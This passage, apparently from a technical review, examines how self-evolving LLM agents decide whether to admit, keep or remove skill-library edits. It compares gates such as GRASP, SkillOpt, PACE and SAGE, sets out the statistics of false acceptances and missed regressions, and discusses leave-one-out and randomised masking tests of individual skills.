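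GRASP admits an edit after only 64% of batches, so it uses about 640 acceptance calls per admitted edit. Testing more frequent updates takes far more calls. With the same gate and four proposals, the method that saves a note after each failure needed 12,065 acceptance calls per batch, and Evo-MedAgent needed 21,060.

GRASP offsets some of this overhead when the agent uses the library. Its skills add about 5,600 tokens to the context, compared with 34,500 to 53,100 for the note-saving methods, SkillX and Evo-MedAgent.

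Repeated tests must also be safe. In MedAgentBench, the grader checks the request the agent would send to the record server, so one attempt can't affect the next. For a live hospital system, an operator would need a separate copy where the agent could repeat a medication order without consequences.

### Other tasks, models and interfaces

GRASP also helped outside medicine. Pass rates rose from 23.3% to 51.7% on ALFWorld, from 20.7% to 41.3% on the simulated online shop WebShop, and from 65.6% to 70.6% on database queries. On open-ended operating-system tasks, the rate rose only from 48.6% to 49.5%, one more success in 105 attempts. Moll and colleagues suggest that the method works best when the same failures recur and success is easy to verify.

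A gate can also miss harm on tasks unlike those in its acceptance set. On two new kinds of tasks in MedAgentBench-v2, DeepSeek V4 Flash passed 83.6% without skills and 67.0% with its GRASP library. The standard deviation with the library was 22.5 points, so some runs must have done much worse than others. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 lost 2 to 3 points on the same tasks, while gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite improved.

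A library that passed the gate with one interface may cause errors with another. FHIR-AgentBench also uses medical records, but its agents call Python tools instead of writing server requests. Without skills, gpt-oss-120b answered 51.5% of its questions correctly. All three libraries from other benchmarks lowered the score, to between 45.7% and 48.3%, though each drop is small compared with the variation between runs. Moll and colleagues attribute the harm to malformed tool calls. A library trained on FHIR-AgentBench itself raised the score to 58.2%.

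Moving a library is less risky when the interface stays the same. Skills from MedAgentBench raised gpt-oss-120b's pass rate on MedAgentBench-v2 from 61.1% to 78.1%, about as much as skills trained on MedAgentBench-v2 itself.

Changing the model that writes and tests the skills can help on some tasks and hurt on others. In MedAgentBench, gpt-oss-120b passed 77.8% of new kinds of tasks with skills that GPT-5.4 had written and tested, compared with 56.3% with its own skills. On familiar tasks, it passed 76.0% with GPT-5.4's skills and 88.8% with its own. An operator who switched to GPT-5.4's library wouldn't see the loss on familiar tasks in GPT-5.4's acceptance results.

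### Gates that compare average scores

To detect a behavioural regression, a gate has to run tasks that the agent can complete with the incumbent. Two other systems run such tasks but decide by the average score. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) improves a single skill document. RSEA, from *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026), rewrites a general strategy, a list of skills and a set of longer procedures.

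SkillOpt accepts a candidate only if its average score on the acceptance set is strictly higher than the incumbent's. When each task is scored pass or fail, this rule is the same as GRASP's net-improvement condition without the regression budget. The gate would therefore accept a candidate with 10 gains and 9 regressions, even though it measures all 9 regressions.

SkillOpt uses regressions to write better edits. After each pass through the training data, it runs 20 tasks with the old and new versions of the skill and sorts the tasks into gains, regressions, repeated failures and repeated successes. A model then writes general guidance based on the results. Removing this step and a related record of which edits had worked lowered the SpreadsheetBench score from 77.5% to 55.0%, but lowered the scores on two other benchmarks by less than 2 points each.

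None of Yang and colleagues' component ablations switches the gate off, although they say their ablations help explain why SkillOpt works and include the gate among the reasons. SkillOpt improved the average in all 52 combinations of model, benchmark and harness. This shows that the whole system is useful, but not how much the gate contributes. The average can also improve despite retention losses like those Lin and colleagues measured.

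In RSEA, a rewrite becomes the working version if it scores at least as well as the current one on the acceptance set. It becomes the final version only if it beats the best score so far. RSEA starts with an empty library, so the agent ends up with no skills if no rewrite beats the empty library's score.

On WebShop, every rewrite lowered the validation score, so RSEA kept the empty library and scored 0.437, about the same as the original agent's 0.429. Dynamic Cheatsheet, which has no gate, scored only 0.136. Nguyen and colleagues present this gap as evidence for their gate, but RSEA and Dynamic Cheatsheet also write different kinds of instructions. Agent Workflow Memory has no gate either, and it had the best score in their WebShop comparison (0.460).

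The direct ablation by Nguyen and colleagues is weaker evidence than its description suggests. They report that removing held-out selection causes a 33-point drop, but this is the difference between a perfect score on the training tasks and 66.7% on the test tasks. With held-out selection, the test score was 67.3%, so the benefit was 0.6 points. The rounded figures fit a difference of one success in 162 runs. The version without held-out selection still chose the best rewrite, but judged it on the training tasks. The ablation therefore tests whether the acceptance tasks should be separate from the training tasks, not whether a system needs a gate.

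RSEA also shows how an average can hide a loss on one kind of task. On ALFWorld, its overall success rate rose from 64.6% to 69.3%, while success on cleaning tasks fell from 80.0% to 73.5%. The drop could partly be chance, but a gate that checks only the average would not detect it. SkillBoost's limits on regressions within groups could catch it if cleaning tasks were one of the groups.

Nguyen and colleagues call their method safe because the final library can't score below an empty library on the acceptance set. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee the same result on other tasks, especially if the acceptance set is small.

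### Gates that check the skill instead of the results

Some gates don't test whether the agent still completes its old tasks. Some methods in Lin and colleagues' comparison save a new document as long as it isn't empty and differs from the old one, while others check its structure. These rules can catch a damaged file but not harmful advice.

*Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (Liu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) presents HASP, which includes a more thorough check of this kind. Its skills are small programs that detect a certain situation and then change the agent's next action or add a warning to its context. For example, if an agent is about to answer too early, a skill can make it read another source first.

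HASP first runs each new program on sampled steps and rejects it if it crashes or returns an output in the wrong format. A review then gives the program five scores between 0 and 1:

| Quality | Weight |
|---|---|
| Concept | 0.25 |
| Trigger | 0.20 |
| Intervention | 0.20 |
| Executability | 0.20 |
| Validation utility | 0.15 |

The weighted total must reach 0.60 for a program that refines an existing skill category, or 0.75 for one that opens a new category. The threshold is higher for new categories because they give the agent more skills to choose from on every later task. HASP sends programs with totals from 0.42 up to 0.60 back for revision.

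The execution check can detect code that would interrupt the agent, but a program can run without errors and still make the agent fail. The review can also let such a program through, because a program with full marks for the first four qualities and none for validation utility would still score 0.85, enough to pass either threshold. A poor validation score therefore couldn't block a program on its own, even if it came from real tasks.

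SkillPivot, the system in *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey* (Feng, Wang and Sun, 2026), relies entirely on a reviewer to decide which skill edits to admit. It finds the step where a failed attempt went wrong and has a stronger model continue from there. If that model succeeds, SkillPivot compares the two endings and proposes an edit to the skill.

A language model then reads the old and new versions of the skill. It gives one score for preserving useful rules and another for adding advice that applies beyond the original failure. SkillPivot admits the edit if both scores are at least 0.5. This can catch a deleted or contradicted rule without rerunning any tasks, but the model has to predict the agent's behaviour from the text alone. It could easily approve a sensible template with a folder name that is wrong for some tasks, like the one Han and colleagues found.

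Feng and colleagues tested the system with and without the reviewer on six groups of 238 questions from ToolQA, a benchmark of questions that require tools. In some groups, accuracy was slightly higher without the reviewer. They argue that the reviewer's main benefit is to prevent gradual decline over many updates, but the experiment doesn't demonstrate this.

Their main results include regressions that the reviewer did not prevent. The researchers updated the skills with one group at a time and tested each version on all six groups. These are the last four versions:

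| Groups used for updates so far | Average of all six groups | Fifth group | Sixth group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57.33% | 58.43% | 58.85% |
| 4 | 57.38% | 54.49% | 57.86% |
| 5 | 58.05% | 56.46% | 54.78% |
| 6 | 59.36% | 59.41% | 59.55% |

The average rose with every update, but after the fourth, accuracy on the fifth group fell by almost 4 points, or about nine questions. After the fifth update, accuracy on the sixth group was back near its original level of 54.63%. Both losses are large compared with the variation between the three test runs. The next update restored most of the lost accuracy, but an operator who checked only the average would have deployed both weaker versions.

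## Statistical analysis and simulation of gate errors

An admission gate can make two kinds of error. In a false acceptance, a candidate that is no better than the incumbent gets in because of lucky results. In a missed regression, an admitted candidate does harm that the acceptance set didn't reveal. A missed regression can occur without a false acceptance if the candidate improves the average but breaks a few untested tasks.

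The two errors need different remedies. Rerunning the same tasks makes false acceptances rarer because a lucky result seldom repeats. Requiring a larger gain also makes them rarer. Neither method reveals a regression on a task outside the acceptance set. Detecting such a regression requires more tasks or better-chosen ones.

### How many tasks it takes to find a regression

Suppose a new skill reliably breaks 5% of the tasks that the agent used to pass. If the gate draws *n* previously passed tasks independently at random, the chance that it draws none of the broken ones is 0.95ⁿ. GRASP tests at most 18 earlier successes, and for 18 such draws this chance is about 40%.

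| Share of earlier successes broken | Chance that 18 tasks all miss the harm | Tasks needed for a 95% chance of including a broken one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 29 |
| 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 1% | 83% | 299 |

The last column is roughly 3 divided by the share. The gates described so far that rerun a few dozen tasks therefore cannot reliably detect a 1% regression, though a dozen skills that each cause one could together break more than a tenth of what the agent used to do.

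These figures are optimistic because they assume that the gate can identify a broken task from the agent's failure, but agents also fail tasks by chance. Suppose each of the 18 tasks has a 10% chance of failing on any run, whatever the skills contain. GRASP's regression budget rejects a candidate that fails more of these tasks than the incumbent does. It would reject a harmless candidate 39% of the time and one that breaks 5% of the tasks 56% of the time, so it would hardly distinguish the two.

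Running each task several times would help with this, but even measuring these 18 tasks perfectly would leave the 40% chance that none of them is affected.

### Edits that pass by luck

The chance of a false acceptance depends on the gate's acceptance rule. *ScienceClaw* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calculates it for a system that edits skills and small programs for research tasks in 23 disciplines. The system's gate has a "noise guard", which requires more gains than regressions, at least *m* gains and at most *v* regressions.

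Take an edit that has no effect and an acceptance set with two tasks. Because of chance, each task turns from a fail into a pass with probability *p*, from a pass into a fail with probability *p*, and otherwise stays the same. A rule that only asks for more gains than regressions admits the edit in two cases:

- both tasks improve, with probability *p*²
- one task improves and the other stays the same, with probability 2*p*(1 − 2*p*)

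The simple rule admits a useless edit with probability 2*p* − 3*p*². A stricter rule that requires two gains admits it with probability *p*². For *p* = 0.1, the simple rule admits 17% of useless edits and the stricter rule admits 1%.

The stricter rule also rejects more good edits. If an edit improves each task with probability 50% and breaks it with probability 10%, the simple rule admits it 65% of the time and the stricter rule 25%.

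The proposition assumes that task outcomes are independent, and its formulas hold only for two affected tasks with *m* = 2 and *v* = 1. The limit on regressions has no effect in this case, because if both tasks improve, neither can regress. The guard's advantage over the simple rule also shrinks as the number of tasks grows. With ten tasks and the same noise, the simple rule would admit a useless edit about 35% of the time and the guard about 21%. To stay as strict on a larger set, the guard would have to require more gains.

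The gate also compares each candidate with the incumbent's stored results instead of running the incumbent again. Suppose the agent passes each of the two tasks half the time, and the stored results are two failures. Every useless candidate then has a 75% chance of passing the simple rule and a 25% chance of passing the guard. These unlucky results make every later candidate look better until one replaces the incumbent.

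Zhang and colleagues' main ablations remove several parts of the gate, including the replay of the task that prompted the edit. None removes only the noise guard, so the benefit of the guard on its own is unknown.

### A test that can stop at any time

A gate that runs tasks one by one could save effort by stopping as soon as the result is clear, but an ordinary significance test isn't valid when used this way. A gate that repeats the test after every task, and accepts the edit the first time *p* falls below 0.05, will accept far more than 5% of useless edits.

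*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) solves this problem with a betting game. The gate runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same tasks and uses only the discordant pairs, where one passes and the other fails. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets half its current wealth on each discordant pair being a gain. A gain multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and a regression multiplies it by 0.5. The gate admits the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20, and rejects it if the tasks run out first.

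| Regressions so far | Gains needed to reach 20 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 13 |
| 5 | 16 |

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each discordant pair is a fair bet or worse, so the average wealth can't exceed 1, no matter when the gate stops. If more than 5% of such candidates reached a wealth of 20, stopping there would make the average more than 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible. The gate therefore admits such a candidate with probability at most 5%, even if it checks after every task. For another error level α, the threshold is 1/α.

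Allowing checks at any time makes PACE somewhat less sensitive. It needs eight gains without a regression, while an exact test on a number of tasks fixed in advance would accept five, since the probability of five heads in a row is 1 in 32.

The guarantee assumes that a useless candidate wins each discordant pair with probability at most one half, whatever the earlier pairs showed. This holds if the gate draws the tasks at random and nobody has fitted the candidate to them.

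### What PACE prevented, and what it costs

ZayxShawn compared PACE with greedy acceptance, which keeps every edit that raises the score on the acceptance set. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters solved school mathematics problems while a second model proposed edits to their system prompt. Each gate used 40 acceptance tasks, and another 120 tasks served only to check its decisions afterwards. An accepted edit counted as a false acceptance if it did not improve the score on those 120 tasks.

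In the first experiment, the prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was known to be a large improvement. In the second, no large improvement was available, and the agents' answers varied from run to run.

| Experiment | Model size | Greedy edits per run | False share of greedy edits | PACE edits per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known improvement | 1.5B | 3.4 | 42% | 1.0 |
| Known improvement | 3B | 3.0 | 30% | 1.0 |
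| No large improvement | 0.5B | 20.7 | 82% | 0.3 |
| No large improvement | 1.5B | 15.3 | 72% | 0.3 |
| No large improvement | 3B | 13.3 | 100% | 0.0 |

In the first experiment, PACE admitted only the real improvement in all five runs with each model. In the second, it admitted about one edit across three runs with each of the two smaller models, and the reported error rates suggest that both edits were false. ZayxShawn summarises the share of false edits under greedy acceptance as 30 to 100%, but it was only 11% in one experiment with another set of mathematics problems.

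A false edit isn't necessarily harmful. All of the 3B model's greedy edits in the second experiment were false, yet its accuracy ended where it began. The 0.5B model lost 4.9 percentage points. When a real improvement was available, greedy acceptance usually found it too, but the 3B model's results varied much more under greedy acceptance than under PACE.

Requiring evidence seems to matter more than the betting scheme. A paired test on a fixed number of tasks did just as well in the first experiment, and it also admitted less than one edit per run in the second. Early stopping did reduce the number of evaluations, with PACE using about 18% fewer than greedy acceptance with the 1.5B model. ZayxShawn claims that PACE copes better with different settings than the fixed-size test, but the published comparison gives figures only for PACE and greedy acceptance.

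PACE does worst on small improvements. If it uses each of the 40 tasks once, it can't admit an edit that fixes fewer than eight of them. In a version of the first experiment with a milder bad instruction, removing the instruction added about 18 points. PACE gained 14 on average, while greedy acceptance gained 18, though 17% of its edits were harmful.

A larger task budget, which ZayxShawn suggests for cases like this, won't always help. With half of the wealth staked on each bet, the wealth tends to shrink unless gains make up more than about 63% of the discordant pairs. After 12 gains and 8 regressions, for example, the wealth is 0.51. An edit that gains on 60% of the discordant pairs is a real improvement, but it would usually fail however many tasks the gate ran. Smaller bets would make such edits detectable, but large improvements would then take more pairs to confirm.

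PACE also has no separate limit on regressions. It would admit a candidate with 13 gains and 3 regressions, because the evidence of overall improvement is strong.

### Making a regression count for more

*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adds such a limit to a paired test. Its gate checks the edits that SkillOpt proposes to a skill document, using a paired comparison that penalises regressions and a test of whether the gains could be due to chance.

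The gate compares the candidate with the incumbent by counting the gains *w* and the regressions *ℓ* on the acceptance tasks. It requires *w* − *λℓ* to be positive, where *λ* is at least 1 and sets how many gains are needed to offset one regression. It also limits the share of the incumbent's successes that the candidate may break.

The test then asks whether gains make up more than *λ*/(1 + *λ*) of the discordant pairs, which is the break-even share. With *λ* = 1 the break-even share is one half, and the calculation is a one-sided version of the McNemar test. With *λ* = 2 it is two thirds. These are the *p*-values for three possible results:

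| Gains | Regressions | *p* with *λ* = 1 | *p* with *λ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.363 | 0.741 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.143 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.039 |

SkillOpt's own gate would admit all three edits because each raises the score. At a threshold of 0.05, the paired test with *λ* = 1 admits the last two. With *λ* = 2 at the same threshold, it admits only the edit without a regression.

Wang and colleagues tested both gates with four models on five benchmarks, giving each gate the same number of proposed edits. SAGE had the higher final score in all 20 model-benchmark pairs, by 8.7 points on average. With DeepSeek-V4 on a benchmark of research-level mathematics, the score rose from 34.2 to 48.8.

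Wang and colleagues also ran the paired comparison without the significance test. The comparison accounts for 6.2 of the 8.7 points, and the test adds the other 2.5. Pairing alone can't explain the 6.2 points, because gains minus regressions equals the change in score. With *λ* = 1 and no limit on regressions, the paired rule would make exactly the same decisions as SkillOpt. Unless the benefit is due to chance, it must come from the penalty or the limit. This is better evidence for penalising regressions than GRASP's ablation, because the effect has the same direction in all 20 settings. But Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs, and they tuned SAGE's parameters on held-out data without stating the values they chose.

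Wang and colleagues define the regression rate as the share of the incumbent's successes that an accepted edit breaks. SAGE lowered this rate in 19 of the 20 settings, in one case from 42.8% to 0%, and the rate was exactly zero in 13 settings. On fresh tasks, chance failures alone would normally produce a few regressions, so these rates probably come from the same tasks that the gate used for its decisions. If so, the results are evidence that the gate enforces its limit, but not that users would see no regressions.

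### Where the burden of proof lies

PACE and SAGE keep the incumbent unless the evidence shows that the candidate is better. A gate could instead accept a change unless it is clearly worse. *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (Hwang, Choi and Lee, 2026) uses both approaches in one system, in which teams of agents improve their own skills and also reorganise the team, for example by adding a role or rewriting the team's rules.

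Both gates use 20 validation problems and compare the number solved with a reference score. A new skill must score higher than the reference, and the chance of doing so well without a real improvement must be at most 30%. The system reverts a team change only if the score is lower and the chance of doing so badly without real harm is at most 30%. These are some of the resulting thresholds:

| Problems solved before the change | New skill admitted at | Team change reverted at |
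|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 or more | never |
| 5 | 7 or more | 3 or fewer |
| 10 | 12 or more | 8 or fewer |
| 12 | 14 or more | 10 or fewer |

If a team solves 10 problems before a change and 9, 10 or 11 after it, the system discards a new skill but keeps a change to the team's structure. Hwang and colleagues argue that the gate should block structural changes only when they are clearly harmful, because the team decided on them under its own rules. For skills, they follow SkillOpt, which accepts only improvements.

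They chose the 30% level because rerunning the same team changes the outcome of about a third of the problems, and with so much noise, a stricter test would rarely catch a real decline. If a team solves about half the problems and chance changes are equally likely in both directions, we estimate that a useless skill would pass about 28% of the time and a team change that causes one more failure in every 20 problems would be kept about 58% of the time. Several such team changes in a row could greatly reduce the number of problems solved.

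The skill gate partly guards against repeated luck because the score of each admitted skill becomes the new reference. If a useless skill is admitted after solving 12 problems, the next one must solve 14. This makes another lucky admission less likely, but it also blocks real improvements that would have passed against the true score.

The experiments don't show which burden of proof works better, because each applies to a different kind of change. Neither gate counts regressions on individual problems. For a skill library, requiring proof of improvement seems the safer default, since every addition also gives the agent one more description to read.

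### Repeating the comparison

*SkillSpec* reduces noise by repeating the paired comparison on the same validation tasks. In each round, a model writes several complete versions of the skill. The gate compares each version with the incumbent, then retests the two with the largest net gains. For most models, this gives each of the two a total of three comparisons. The gate admits a version only if its net gains add up to at least three tasks and no comparison shows a net loss.

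An edit can still pass if the same task regresses in every comparison, as long as gains on other tasks offset the loss. The first comparison is also biased, because the gate uses it to choose the finalists and then counts it again as evidence. Suppose there are 40 validation tasks and a useless edit produces a gain or a regression on each with probability 10%. A finalist that was ahead by three tasks in the first comparison will pass if it avoids a net loss in each of the other two, and it does so about a third of the time. Counting only the new comparisons would remove this bias.

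With this gate, *SkillSpec* had a higher average score across six benchmarks than SkillOpt on each of four models, by 0.5 to 6.0 points. The two systems also write their candidates differently, so the gate may not be the reason.

In a second phase, *SkillSpec* reorganises the admitted skill and uses a simpler gate, which compares scores from a single run. A small improvement in the score can hide many broken answers. In the final test of GPT-5.4 Nano on a question-answering benchmark, the reorganised skill fixed 58 answers and broke 52, for a net gain of 6 out of 1,400. The broken answers are 5.2% of those that were correct before, though some of these changes are probably due to chance.

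### A tolerance that scales with the noise

If a gate allows no regressions, chance failures will block nearly every edit. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) found that a fixed allowance also has a problem, using a simulation of a bank's compliance checks. The simulated agent decides whether to flag a customer, and when regulators change the rule, the system has to adapt its instructions.

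The gate admits an edit only if the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in the targeted kind of error lies above zero and the edit makes at most 0.5% of previously correct decisions wrong. In 90 runs, the gate admitted 144 of 7,449 candidate edits, and none of the admitted edits increased the number of errors on a separate half of the historical cases.

But when the rule change was largest, the gate rejected the exactly correct edit 24 times, and the system recovered in only 5 of 10 runs. The cause is the simulated noise, which reverses 2% of the decisions, always in the same cases. If the old instructions give the wrong answer in one of these cases, the noise makes the agent right by accident. Correcting the instructions then makes the agent's final answer wrong, which the gate counts as a regression.

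The number of such cases grows with the number of decisions the edit corrects. In one run with a medium-sized change, the correct edit altered about 1,250 decisions. Two percent of these is 25, which is close to the 21 regressions the gate recorded and still within the limit. A larger correction exceeds the limit, so a fixed tolerance blocks the most useful repairs first.

Doubling the tolerance to 1% let the system recover in all 10 runs without admitting a harmful edit. Akhtyamov proposes a tolerance that grows with the expected noise on the cases an edit changes, but hasn't tested it.

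The simulation uses no language model. Its agent follows fixed rules, and the candidates come from a short list that includes the correct repair. Real agents also don't make chance errors on the same cases every time. If the 2% noise were independent between runs, an agent with unchanged instructions would still get about 2% of the previously correct cases wrong on a second run, four times what the gate allows. An operator would have to measure this rate with repeated runs before choosing a tolerance.

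The finding of no harmful admissions is also weaker than it sounds. Akhtyamov points out that the gate's cases and the separate cases are alternate entries from the same stream and labelled by the same rule, so an edit that works on one set will almost always work on the other.

### One decision or a whole run

The mathematical guarantees for PACE and SAGE apply to one candidate at a time, but a gate may test thousands as a library grows over months. If 20 useless candidates each have a 5% chance of passing the gate, and the tests are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

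| Rule | What it guarantees | How far the guarantee reaches |
|---|---|---|
| PACE | A useless candidate gets in with probability at most α | One candidate, with any number of checks |
| SAGE | A candidate at or below the break-even share passes the test with probability at most α | One comparison |
| ScienceClaw's noise guard | A formula for the chance that a useless edit gets in | One candidate, with independent outcomes |
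| ScienceClaw's update rule | The stored validation score never falls | The whole run, but only for stored scores |

The last guarantee does cover a whole run, but it is weak evidence of real performance, because a stored score can rise every time through luck while the agent gets worse.

Dividing the 5% among all the candidates can limit the risk for a whole run. With 20 candidates, each gets 0.25%, which raises PACE's threshold from 20 to 400. A candidate without regressions then needs 15 gains instead of 8. If the number of candidates is unknown, the first can get half of the 5%, the second a quarter, and so on, but the tenth would need 25 gains without a regression. ZayxShawn tried a less strict correction, which aims to control the share of accepted edits that are false, and found that it sometimes missed the one real improvement.

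These corrections also assume that each test is valid given everything that happened before it. Reusing the acceptance set undermines this assumption, because the library gradually overfits to those tasks and later edits build on the overfitted library. ZayxShawn argues that PACE keeps this problem small in practice, but says the proof doesn't cover it. Wang and colleagues state the same limit for SAGE.

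Reusing acceptance tasks can also cause false rejections. If the library contains advice that helps only on those tasks, an edit that removes it will look like a regression, even if the edit improves the agent on all other tasks.

Drawing new tasks for every decision would solve the problem, but there are rarely enough labelled tasks to do so. An operator could at least replace part of the acceptance set from time to time. The final test set becomes less reliable in the same way if the operator uses its results to choose which version to keep.

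### Failures that the acceptance set can't show

The 40% figure for 18 tasks assumes that the gate draws them from the same mix of work that the agent will do. If an operator takes all of them from one benchmark and the new skill breaks only a kind of task that benchmark doesn't include, the chance of missing the harm is 100%, however many tasks the gate runs.

In an extreme case from Akhtyamov's simulation, one version of the system had no gate and kept any edit that reduced the errors visible in recent decisions. Analysts reviewed every customer the agent flagged but only 5% of those it cleared, so most missed flags stayed invisible. The system learned to flag fewer customers. In the medium-sized version of one rule change, its false-alarm rate matched that of the correct instructions, but it cleared an average of 80% of the customers it should have flagged. A significance test on the same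 visible errors would have confirmed the improvement, because false alarms did fall.

Skill libraries can have the same blind spot if users report some failures more often than others. Users complain when an agent stops with an error message, but they may not notice a plausible wrong number in a spreadsheet. Acceptance tasks that come only from complaints would then contain few of these unnoticed errors. Fully checking a random sample of apparently successful runs would help fill the gap.

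An acceptance set can also contain the right tasks with outdated answers. When Akhtyamov kept the labels from before the rule change, the gate rejected all 8,490 candidates, including the exactly correct one, which appeared 470 times. The old labels made each correct repair look like a large regression. Somebody therefore has to check that the agent's earlier successes are still correct before a gate protects them.

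## Removal experiments on individual skills

An admission gate judges a skill when it arrives, but the skill's effect can change as the library grows around it. A counterfactual removal test measures what the skill contributes now. In the simplest version, leave-one-out removal, the evaluator runs a task several times with the full library and several times without one skill, then compares the results:

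effect of a skill on a task = pass rate with the full library − pass rate without the skill

A positive effect means the skill helps on that task, and a negative effect means it causes failures. With three runs per condition, one unlucky run changes the estimate by 33 percentage points, so the evaluator usually has to average over many tasks to get a reliable result.

### Keep, rewrite or remove

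*SkillBrew* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses leave-one-out runs to maintain a library of short written skills. For each task, a search adds up to three skills to the agent's context. On ALFWorld, the agent attempts 200 training tasks with these skills, then repeats each task once per retrieved skill with that skill left out, so a task with three skills takes four runs.

For each skill, GPT-5.4 reads all the pairs of runs, sorted by whether the agent passed with the skill and without it. It then chooses one of three verdicts:

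- **Keep** a skill that is useful as it stands.
- **Rewrite** a skill if its harmful cases trace back to the same sentence and an edit could fix it.
- **Remove** a skill if its basic idea is wrong, or if it does so little that another skill would make better use of the space.

The system can't automatically restore a removed skill, so the prompt instructs the model to require stronger evidence before removing one and to prefer rewriting when in doubt. For example, one skill for finding household objects at first had the agent visit the destination before searching. After several rewrites, it had the agent pick up the object first if it was already in view.

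These verdicts are only proposals. Another model call combines them with newly written skills to make several candidate libraries, and the current library is always included as a candidate. The system tests the candidates on separate tasks and scores each on utility (the summed leave-one-out effects of its skills, averaged over tasks), diversity (how little the skills overlap) and coverage (how widely the agent's searches use them). Utility has priority, and the other two scores decide between candidates whose utility is within 0.03 of the best.

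With Qwen2.5-7B as the agent, the final libraries reached 59.0% on ALFWorld and 38.4% on WebShop, compared with 31.2% and 19.5% for an agent without skills. Hu and colleagues also restricted the edits that the system could make:

| Edits allowed | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Add | 47.0% | 26.4% |
| Add and remove | 48.3% | 34.5% |
| Add and rewrite | 53.5% | 37.6% |
| Add, rewrite and remove | 59.0% | 38.4% |

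Rewriting helped more than removal on both benchmarks. Hu and colleagues explain that most harmful skills contain something worth saving, which fits these results. But they report no repeated runs, and some differences are only a few tasks. The first row's scores are also identical to those of the paper's Voyager baseline, so they may come from Voyager rather than from SkillBrew with two kinds of edit switched off.

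The procedure removes a skill from the search results for one task but leaves it in the library, so an agent that was given three skills repeats the task with two. If the skill were deleted from the library, the fourth-best match could take its place. The test therefore misses a skill that is harmless in itself but keeps a more useful one out of the top three. The same could happen in Voyager, which retrieves the top five skills.

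SkillBrew also stores the result of each run and reuses it whenever the same task comes up with the same skills. This avoids more than 60% of the runs from the second round on, but a lucky or unlucky result can influence several rounds of decisions.

### When two skills do the same job

Leave-one-out removal can give the wrong answer even without any noise. Suppose two skills, A and B, both tell an agent to convert dates stored as text before sorting a table. These are its invented pass rates on tasks with such dates:

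| Skills available | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| A and B | 90% |
| A only | 90% |
| B only | 90% |
| Neither | 40% |

Removing either A or B alone makes no difference because the other is still there. Both skills therefore look useless, but deleting both lowers the pass rate by 50 points. The safe procedure is to delete one and then retest the other in the smaller library.

SkillBrew's utility score has the same weakness. A library with both skills scores zero on these tasks because removing either one changes nothing, and a library with neither scores zero because there is nothing to remove. A candidate that deletes both would therefore tie with the incumbent. A candidate that deletes only one would score 0.5 and win, but only if the model proposes it.

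The opposite error occurs when two skills work only as a pair. Removing either one eliminates the pair's entire benefit, so adding the two losses together counts that benefit twice.

Duplicate skills may help explain why utility alone was a poor guide. When Hu and colleagues selected libraries only by utility, the agent completed 45.8% of the ALFWorld tasks, 13 percentage points less than with all three scores. The diversity score favours libraries with fewer duplicates, which would make the leave-one-out results more informative.

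### Switching many skills on and off at once

Randomised masking avoids some of these problems by removing many skills together. *Not All Skills Help* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a system called ASSAY. The system draws 12 random sets of skills, and each skill has an independent 40% chance of being included in each set. The agent attempts 15 development tasks with each set, for 180 runs per model. The tasks come from AppWorld, a benchmark where the agent writes code to operate simulated apps, such as those for email, shopping and payments.

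Every run counts as 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. The estimated effect of skill *j* on task *i* is:

*C*(*j*, *i*) = mean result on task *i* with skill *j* − mean result on task *i* without skill *j*

The other skills also vary between runs, but because the choice is random, they have no systematic tendency to appear more often with skill *j* than without it. Over many random sets, their effects average out. Wang and colleagues then calculate two figures for each skill:

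- the mean effect, which is the average of *C*(*j*, *i*) over all tasks
- the range, which is the largest *C*(*j*, *i*) minus the smallest

Masking can detect the redundant skills in the earlier example. Suppose the evaluator includes A and B independently, each in half of the runs. Runs with A pass 90% of the time. Runs without A pass 90% of the time if B is present and 40% if it isn't, which averages 65%. The estimated effect of A is therefore 25 percentage points, and the effect of B is the same by symmetry.

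This quantity measures what a skill adds to a random part of the library, whereas leave-one-out removal measures the effect of deleting the skill from the full library. GPT-5.1's library had 103 skills, so a masked run included about 41 of them. A skill that is useful in that setting may be redundant when all 103 are present, and two conflicting skills will appear together less often than in normal use.

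### What the two designs cost

For a library of 50 skills tested on 100 tasks with three repeats, leave-one-out removal needs 50 × 100 × 3 = 15,000 runs, plus 300 control runs with the full library. In a masked test, every run includes some skills and omits others, so each run contributes to the estimates for all 50 skills.

If every run had a 50% chance of success, 600 masked runs would estimate the 50 mean effects as precisely as the 15,300 leave-one-out runs, because both designs would compare about 300 runs with each skill to about 300 without it.

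Real masked results are often noisier, because each run includes a different subset of the other 49 skills. Suppose the agent passes 95% of the time with nearly the full library but only half the time with a random half of it. The variance is then about five times as large, so the masked test needs about 3,200 runs for the same precision, which is still far fewer than 15,300.

The saving applies to estimates of a skill's average effect over all tasks. With 600 masked runs, each of the 100 tasks gets only six, which is too few to tell how a skill affects that task. SkillBrew instead saves runs by testing only the skills retrieved for each task, so the number of runs depends on the three retrieval places rather than on the size of the library.

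### A skill that helps on some tasks and hurts on others

One skill in GPT-5.1's library had the agent check that names in notes unambiguously matched its contacts before requesting a payment. The skill's mean effect was close to zero (−0.03), but its estimated effect was +0.50 on tasks about settling shared expenses, where names can be ambiguous, and −0.67 on single-app tasks, where the agent wasted effort on irrelevant contacts.

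If these estimates are right, the average is a poor basis for deciding whether to keep the skill, because keeping it would harm the single-app tasks and deleting it would harm the expense tasks. More than 90% of the library's skills had a range above 0.40, and Wang and colleagues conclude that nearly every skill helps on some tasks and hurts on others.

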